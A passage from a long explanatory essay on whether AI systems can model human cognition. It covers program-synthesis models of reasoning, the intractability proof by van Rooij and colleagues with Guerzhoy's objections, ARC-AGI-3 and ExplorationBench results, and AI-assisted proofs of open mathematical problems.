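A rival programme uses a language model to write an explicit model of the situation, and takes its answers from that model instead of having the language model imitate people directly. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people do something similar when they hear about an unfamiliar situation. They pick out the few things that matter, build a small mental model from them and reason within it.

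Their system uses Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that Centaur is based on. Given a story about a canoe race, it works in five steps:

1. It translates the reported results and the questions into lines of code.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge, for instance that a rower's strength stays the same but effort varies from race to race.
3. It lists which of these things depend on which.
4. It turns all this into a program with an element of chance, which can generate imaginary tournaments.
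5. It runs the program many times, throws away the tournaments that contradict the reported results, and takes its answers from the rest.

Such a program weighs a surprising result against earlier evidence. Suppose Alice has won several times, and the program puts the probability that she is strong at 90%. She then loses to a poor team, which would happen 20% of the time if she were strong (perhaps because she wasn't trying) and 60% of the time if she were weak. The probability that she is strong falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06), or 75%. When Llama answered directly, a single upset sometimes cancelled or reversed its judgement of who was faster. People's judgements changed less, and so did the program's.

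Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, with 78 participants, the story spelled out how strength and effort affect the result. In the second, with 80, participants had to supply this themselves. The third added comments by other people, such as that a competitor had pulled a muscle or had just taken an energy drink, and 20 participants judged the extended stories. The system's agreement with people was generally within the range of agreement between two groups of people. It matched people's judgments better than Llama alone did, whether or not Llama wrote out its reasoning, except in the biathlon, where the two did about equally well. The system's lead was largest in the third experiment.

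The third experiment is the most important because psychologists' hand-written models cannot handle details that nobody anticipated, such as an energy drink. However, the system's instructions included example programs for the other sports, and it had trouble with remarks about the order of events until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent time. The human answers also varied a good deal, which makes it easier for a model to fall within the human range. Wong and colleagues did not compare the system with Centaur or the strongest reasoning models. They expect such models to do better than Llama on their own, but also to write better programs.

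In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues applied the idea to people's wrong answers on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which use coloured grids like those in ConceptARC. They gave a language model a program that solves a puzzle correctly, along with a person's wrong answer to the same puzzle, and asked the model to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the person's grid exactly.

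In one puzzle, the solver must find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits the squares around it. Some people apparently only mirrored the pattern, and a program that does the same can leave out 14 lines of the correct program. In another puzzle, the correct answer was the least common object, but some people seem to have picked the object furthest to the right, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

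After leaving out answers that looked like slips or guesses, LeGris and colleagues found programs that reproduced 49.1% of the wrong answers (3,636 of 7,402). On the puzzles where they tried every possible one-line change to the correct programs, those changes reproduced only about 26% of the wrong answers. On one of the two sets of puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method tends to shorten programs anyway, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where the programs became only 5% shorter. People therefore seem to settle for simpler rules than the puzzles require. The language models in the study showed the same tendency, and produced simpler rules when run with less reasoning effort.

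The 49.1% is not comparable with Centaur's scores, because Centaur predicts choices that are not in its input, while this method finds programs that reproduce answers it has been given. Such a program may fit by coincidence, and the method found at least two different programs for half of the wrong answers it could explain. LeGris and colleagues also say that a program represents the rule someone may have applied but leaves open how they arrived at it. A stricter test would use the program that fits a person's mistake to predict their answer on a new grid, then check whether they make the same mistake again.

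## 2023–2026: A proof that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned, and the replies

Centaur and the models tested in CogGym match people's behaviour only partly, but larger and newer models generally match it better. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that no feasible amount of data and computing power would produce a machine that behaves as people do. They accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so that some program would behave like a person. They claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

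### Problems that take too long

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Researchers call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time method. The table shows how long different numbers of steps would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

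| Size *n* | *n*³ steps (polynomial) | *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps (in between) | 2ⁿ steps (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 5 hours | 40 trillion years |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. In 3-SAT, one such problem, the task is to decide whether any guest list satisfies a set of conditions, each about three people, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays away". Anyone can quickly check a proposed list, but with *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible lists.

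A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This belief is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction. They show that a fast method for solving it could also be used to quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

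### What the engineer has to learn

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples of human behaviour from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of *m* digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

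P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something humanlike in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, because its probability of success only has to meet the same condition.

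Suppose a person decides whether to walk or wait for a bus based on three yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining, whether a bus is due and whether they are late. These facts give eight possible situations. A rule chooses walking or waiting for each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

| Yes-or-no facts | Situations | Possible rules for choosing between two behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
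| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A huge number of possible rules does not by itself make learning hard. Suppose Ingenia knows that the person with ten facts to consider either bases each decision on just one of them or always does the same thing. That leaves only 22 rules, and ten random examples would identify the right one at least 98% of the time. So van Rooij and colleagues could not prove that learning is intractable just by counting the possible rules.

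### The steps of the proof

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver can sample pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of digits and *y* is a single digit. The solver knows that either some efficient program of at most size *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program that small does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Although the two cases are very different, a solver who has not found a good program cannot easily tell whether none exists or the search has missed it.

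The reduction works as follows:

1. Suppose that some method solves Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour in it, and set the limit *K* to *k*.
3. Run the method on some samples, then test the program it produces on new ones.
4. Repeat this a manageable number of times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

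If the right answer is "chance", no program of the permitted size can beat a coin toss. If it is "perfect", the method will almost certainly produce, within the permitted number of attempts, a program that can. Testing on new samples distinguishes the two cases even if the program's advantage is small. A program that is right 55% of the time will get about 5,500 of 10,000 samples right, while a coin toss will hardly ever get more than 5,200. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so if that is impossible, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

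Because the procedure relies on random samples, the conclusion also requires that no fast method that uses randomness can solve NP-hard problems. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that this assumption, like P ≠ NP, is widely believed but unproved. Van Rooij and colleagues call the learning problem "provably infeasible", but their proof depends on this assumption.

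The proof also depends on the size limit. If the method could write programs longer than *k*, one of them might beat a coin toss even when no program within the limit can, and step 5 would give the wrong answer. The proof therefore does not directly cover engineers who use a much larger program than the task requires, as companies that train neural networks often do.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

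Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that today's systems cannot have solved an intractable problem, because companies trained them in a feasible amount of time. They write that these systems therefore "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately", and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a mind.

They apply the same argument to general abilities such as language and perception. They also say that engineers could not model the mind piece by piece, because modeling each part and putting the parts together quickly would be a fast method for modeling the whole, which the theorem rules out.

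### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy objects mainly to step 2. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and they need not resemble human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method works for every such distribution. An engineer who wants to imitate people needs a method that works for just one distribution, that of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

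Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with the task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The article's proof goes through unchanged if "human behaviour" is replaced with "sorting by brightness", yet a computer can learn this task easily. He also compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because such puzzles are NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve the puzzle quickly if each of its conditions mentions only two variables.

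Van Rooij and her colleagues stress that a computer must be able to sample from their distributions in polynomial time, so the distributions are not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak. It still allows a "person" whose every action comes from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recognition, and nobody has shown that people behave like that.

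A defender of the proof could answer that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that people who carry out long procedures write down intermediate steps, which a learner could also study, and that most of these procedures already exist as computer programs. The theorem's low standard also weakens the defender's answer, because Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance on average. It could fail whenever someone calculates a hash function by hand and still pass easily on everything else people do.

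The objection also affects the claim that the theorem sets a minimum difficulty for the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers must face a harder problem than Ingenia, because Ingenia has perfect data and a low standard to meet. But Ingenia's method also has to work for every distribution, while real engineers' methods don't. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem sets no such minimum.

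In a 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, the appearance of people on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. The argument is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Human evolution is therefore better evidence that a search can produce a mind than that training on data will produce one in a few decades.

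Wu and colleagues mention the intractability argument among the debates that led them to build CogGym, which also provides some direct evidence. The best models' answers were far closer to people's than unrelated answers would be. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that today's systems do not capture human behaviour "even approximately", at least for the common-sense questions in CogGym. No single score can refute the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. NP-hardness does not explain the remaining gap either, since it does not predict any particular score.

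The surviving theorem is about learning in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can learn every efficiently generated pattern that a short program could predict. Guerzhoy notes that researchers have known the general point since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A learner can succeed only if its inductive bias suits what it has to learn. The theorem does not settle whether any network's bias suits human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that one does. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved artificial general intelligence inevitable.

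### AI as a tool for theory

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that cognitive science should stop treating trained systems as models of people and instead use ideas from computer science to develop theories. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Their claim that nobody can build one depends on the theorem, but the rest of their argument does not.

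They recommend complexity theory itself as one tool. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people planning a party choose the largest group in which everyone gets on. This is an NP-hard problem called Clique, and 30 acquaintances can form more than a billion groups. People manage to choose guests anyway, so they probably do something else. Perhaps they settle for a fairly large group, or find the largest one only when few of their acquaintances have quarrelled. These revised theories predict different mistakes, so the psychologist can test them without training a network.

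Another argument, which Guest also made against Centaur, is that predicting something is not the same as explaining it. A Radboud University news article reports a comparison with tide tables, which gave the times of high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. This argument would hold even if a network could learn to imitate people perfectly.

Imperfect models can still be useful to theorists. Centaur helped its makers find a simple account of how people choose between products, and that account can be tested whether or not Centaur resembles a mind. Without the theorem, researchers cannot dismiss all models in advance as decoys and have to judge each one on the evidence.

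### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of a well-known assumption about how hard NP problems are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, said that every method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that, apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's method needs at most

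2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a computer-checked proof, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler refutation that appeared a month later.

As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* can be right. But it shrinks very slowly, from 1 at 65,536 variables to 0.75 at 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion), with base-2 logarithms. The number of steps therefore still grows much faster than any polynomial. ETH was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, as Beame's *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024) explain, so its failure leaves P versus NP open.

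The theorem needs only NP-hardness and the assumption about randomised methods, so the refutation does not affect it. Some of the surrounding claims need stronger assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity "will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources", and van Rooij and Guest make a similar claim in a separate article. But even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem might need only *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, which at size 100 would take five hours instead of 40 trillion years. To show exponential growth, they would have had to assume something like ETH and check how much larger the reduction makes the problem.

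| Claim | What it rests on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method solves the learning problem for every distribution | NP-hardness, and no fast randomised methods for NP-hard problems | None |
| Learning at human scale takes astronomical resources | Exponential or similarly fast growth, and evidence that human behaviour is a hard case | ETH can no longer support the growth |
| Trained systems do not explain the mind just by predicting behaviour | Arguments about explanation | None |

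The refutation does not make human behaviour any easier to learn either. Fortnow says the new method does not speed up other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Nobody has shown that it helps with Perfect-vs-Chance. Fortnow also says the consequences researchers drew from ETH may still be true. One was that Clique takes exponential time. A psychologist who relied on that for the party example can no longer use ETH to support it, though Clique is still NP-hard.

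The events of October may reasonably lower confidence in P ≠ NP a little. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier on why people believed several such conjectures. One reason for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed. The same reason supported a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and that conjecture has now also been refuted. P ≠ NP has further support that the 3SUM conjecture lacked, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. If P equals NP, the theorem's conclusion fails, but Guerzhoy's objection applies either way.

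## 2026: Learned systems master unfamiliar games and prove open theorems

In 2017 people still needed far less practice than learned systems. The DQN had played *Frostbite* for hundreds of hours, while people picked it up in minutes. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set, but only after tens of billions of frames of play. A year later EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% of the human one after about two hours of play on each of 26 games. It learned to predict what its moves would lead to and searched through those predictions before acting, so some of the gain came from the kind of model building that Lake and colleagues had recommended. On *Frostbite*, however, EfficientZero scored less than a tenth of the human reference.

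These systems still learned every game from scratch. Large language models start a new game with much prior knowledge, as people do, so comparing them with people is fairer. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a set of games designed for that comparison.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things.

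*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the design, describes an attempt to test only reasoning. The games advance only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. They contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that one shape can enclose another and that some things pursue goals. This knowledge is close to what Lake and colleagues called start-up software.

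The games also had to differ from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. On every level except the easy first one, random play was supposed to win at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard. A typical attempt took about seven minutes.

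The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation uses half of these to test commercial models and keeps the other half for its annual competition.

### How the score works

A player gets a score for each level it completes:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the player took, and *h* is roughly the median number taken by people who finished the level. If *h* is 10 and a machine takes 100 actions, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. A machine that takes fewer than *h* actions can score a little over 100% on a level, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

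Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10%.

The squaring makes a low score hard to interpret. A model that finished every level of every game, but took three times as many actions as people, would score 11%. Most people would also fall short of 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

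The score counts only actions in the game, and a model can compute for any length of time between moves. The score therefore measures a kind of sample efficiency but not how much computing the model needs.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The best model scored about 0.5% on the foundation's test of adaptation when the test launched in March. In a paper dated April, the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". By September a model had scored almost perfectly on the test.

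| Released or tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness using the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

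All of these scores are for private games. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for the same model, presumably with the other type of harness.

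OpenAI had explained in July why the harness matters so much. Its models reason privately before they choose each move. The foundation's harness at the time discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

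The scores with memory seem the better measure of what the models can do. A psychologist who made people forget their reasoning after every move would not conclude that they were bad at games. The two settings also contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. The Decoder reports that Chollet has accepted general-purpose settings like these, provided that companies state the settings and the cost. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms and for testing how well a model performs with only the notes it keeps.

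Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise. The foundation warns in its paper that developers could generate large numbers of them for this purpose, and it suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on those puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model used the right colours anyway, so it had probably seen a lot of similar material in training.

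Outsiders don't know whether any company trained its models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Skill at ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous set of puzzles, isn't enough to do well on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, both released in the autumn, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the puzzles but 72.4% and 2.6% on the games. Something in Sonnet's training or harness explains the difference, possibly practice on similar games or more general experience of long tasks. The private games are unlike the public ones, so a model could not have succeeded just by memorising the public set.

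Human players are still much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at most about $21 a game.

### Writing the game as a program

In July, between the scores of 7.8% and 62.7%, another group showed how much a model could gain from building an explicit model of each game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that has a language model work as a physicist would. Suppose a game shows a red square, some grey cells and a yellow cell. Schema's procedure would go roughly like this:

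1. The model guesses what the grid contains, for example a red player, grey walls and a yellow target.
2. It writes a program for how the game works. In the first version, one of the keys moves the red square up one cell.
3. It runs the program on all the moves made so far and compares the predicted grids with the real ones. If the red square once stayed where it was below a grey cell, the prediction is wrong, and the model adds a rule that grey cells block movement.
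4. Once the program reproduces what has happened, the model uses it to search for moves that would reach the yellow cell. This costs no actions in the real game.
5. It plays those moves. If the game does something the program did not predict, the model revises the program or its guess about the objects.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99.0%. The harness did not change the models' connection strengths. However, Zeng and colleagues first ran each game with a cheaper model or setting, ran it again with a stronger one if the score was below 80, and kept the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so these results do not belong in the table above. Part of Schema's advantage over the official harness must come from better memory, so the fairest comparison is with the 38.3% that GPT-5.6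 Sol scored on the same games when it could keep its reasoning. The model's score with Schema is still 57 points higher than that.

The program in step 2 is a causal model in Lake and colleagues' sense, because it represents what each action does. It should therefore allow changes of goal without retraining, which they thought the DQN could not do. A player who wanted to touch every cell once, or to lose as fast as possible, could search the same program for different moves.

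Schema also offers an answer to Botvinick and colleagues' objection that nobody can write a model by hand for every subject. A learned network proposes the objects and the rules, and the engineers supply only the general procedure of guessing, testing and planning.

It is less clear whether people play this way. They surely form and revise guesses about what things are and what the keys do, but they don't write Python, and they can't check a guess exactly against every earlier move. The score measures the number of actions, so a person and a machine could score similarly while making very different guesses. Researchers could compare the machines' attempts move by move with the 2,893 human attempts the foundation recorded, to see whether both try the same things first and make the same mistakes.

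The strongest models seem to do something like Schema without being told to. According to ARC Prize's report, GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. These notes are better evidence of how a model works than the explanation Claude gave afterwards of how it added numbers, because GPT-6 Astra wrote them during the game and, with the standard harness, depended on them for later moves.

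It may not matter much whether the notes take the form of a program that simulates the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, points out that his earlier system combined executable models with regular simplification and exact replay of past moves, so nobody could tell from its score which of these had helped. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research in which a model kept a full log of its past moves and looked up only the relevant parts. It scored about as well as Schema with between a quarter and a sixth of the text. The model still used programs heavily, writing 734 scripts for the 25 public games in Strands' own test. Some of Schema's success may therefore come from organised memory and the ability to search it with code.

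### When the manual is wrong

The rules of the ARC games are new, but they rarely conflict with what a model already knows. *ExplorationBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University, tests that harder case. One part of it uses a small invented programming language with a manual that is wrong in many places. According to the manual, EMIT(100) prints 100, but it actually prints 127. The language secretly combines every whole number with 27, by writing both in binary and putting a 1 wherever they differ:

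100 = 1100100

27 = 0011011

result = 1111111 = 127

There are 31 such things to discover. A model gets the manual and some worked examples, then has four rounds to write programs, run them and look at the output. Afterwards it has to solve 70 new tasks without running anything. Each model went through this three times.

| Model | Before exploring | Best run | Worst run | Given the correct rules, without exploring |
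|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 88.1% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 79.0% | 5.7% | 53.8% |

The best runs are hard to reconcile with the view that learned models can only interpolate between things they have seen. Both the manual and everything in their training about how programming languages treat numbers would have led them to the wrong answer. The models scored between 0.5% and 11.0% when they had the same number of turns but could not run programs, so they did learn the rules from their experiments.

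Choosing the experiments themselves also helped most of the models. When the researchers instead gave each model the experiments from its own best run, in order, nine of the ten did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol even did better after exploring than after receiving a complete list of the correct rules, probably because exploring had given it practice in using them.

The worst runs support Marcus's long-standing complaint that these systems are unreliable. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% on one run and 5.7% on another with the same budget. Even when a model had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. The models in the table date from July to September 2026. Stronger ones have come out since, but nobody has reported their results on this test.

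### Open problems in mathematics

GPT-5.6 Sol could not finish most of the games, which take people a few minutes, at least while the harness kept deleting its reasoning. Its low score had puzzled OpenAI partly because the model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any one line is removed, it contains a set of closed loops such that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work because every edge lies between two faces.

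On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

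In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that wherever else it equals zero, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2.

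This matters because the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards, the error is smaller than

√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Before November, mathematicians could check this for particular values of *x* but could not be sure that it always held.

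Alpöge and Claude's proof has been checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but this means reading a few lines instead of a whole proof.

These results rule out memorisation, an explanation of success that has come up throughout this dispute, because the open problems had no proofs for a model to memorise. A model may have recombined published methods, but mathematicians do that too, and critics from Fodor and Pylyshyn onwards doubted that networks could reliably recombine familiar parts.

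### Marcus's reply

Marcus responded in posts on 7 October and 22 November 2026, attributing the success to human guidance, a proof checker that caught the models' mistakes, the vast library of formal mathematics they could draw on, and the fact that machines can verify answers in mathematics. If he is right, the results are little evidence of how the same systems would do in areas without those advantages.

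The point about human guidance applies more to the Riemann hypothesis than to the October manuscripts. Alpöge is an expert who worked with Claude, and readers cannot tell from the finished proof how much each of them contributed. But a single prompt leaves little room for guidance, and Anthropic reports that one of its models found the core of its new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. People still chose those problems and stated them precisely, which is often a difficult part of mathematical research, though it was not what had stopped earlier attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

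Not every result depended on a proof checker. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, found in November that only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. A checker catches mistakes like the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts, but something else has to come up with the proofs it checks.

Volunteers have spent years building a library of definitions and theorems in Lean. A model can cite these in a formal proof instead of starting from the axioms, which saves a great deal of work. Mathematicians also rely on earlier theorems, and nobody thinks less of a new one because its proof cites them. Lake and colleagues similarly defended the prior knowledge that people bring to the game *Frostbite*.

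Marcus is more convincing about verification, because it helps whether or not the model understands anything. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on any one attempt. If it makes 300 attempts and a checker tests each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the checker will pick it out. If the model writes 300 essays on the causes of a war and one of them is excellent, no program can pick that one out. (A model can make many attempts within a single prompt by trying different approaches before it answers.) A checker also helps in training, because engineers can use it to reward every correct answer automatically, which lets the model practise on millions of problems.

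Others less sceptical than Marcus have reached a similar view. The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 says today's reasoning models can automate a domain if they contain enough knowledge about it and it provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The slow improvement on CogGym's common-sense questions is consistent with this.

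The games are consistent with this explanation, although they have no stated rules, because a model can see whether a level has ended and can compare every prediction with the next grid. In *ExplorationBench* too, the model sees exactly what each program prints. None of these tests requires a model to decide what would count as a good answer.

Depending on feedback doesn't show that the abilities themselves are narrow, because human experts depend on it too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only in fields that are regular enough to learn and offer good opportunities to do so. Firefighting and chess meet these conditions, while political forecasting mostly does not. Before 2026, hardly anyone would have described proving the Riemann hypothesis as a narrow or mechanical task. It is still unclear how far abilities that a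 model learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to tasks without them, and neither the games nor the theorems test this. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### Who deserves the credit?

When a network writes a program, runs it and uses the result, both the network and the program contribute to the answer. Advocates of learning can point out that the network learned to write the program, while advocates of hybrids can point out that the program consists of explicit symbols and exact rules, which they said networks needed. Whether this supports one side or both depends on which of their claims is being assessed.

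Marcus had long claimed that networks do better with symbolic tools, and the evidence for this is now very strong. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 57 points on the public games when Schema had it write each game as a program. A smaller experiment also supports the claim. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that solved 13.3% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition at 24%, and the combined system scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

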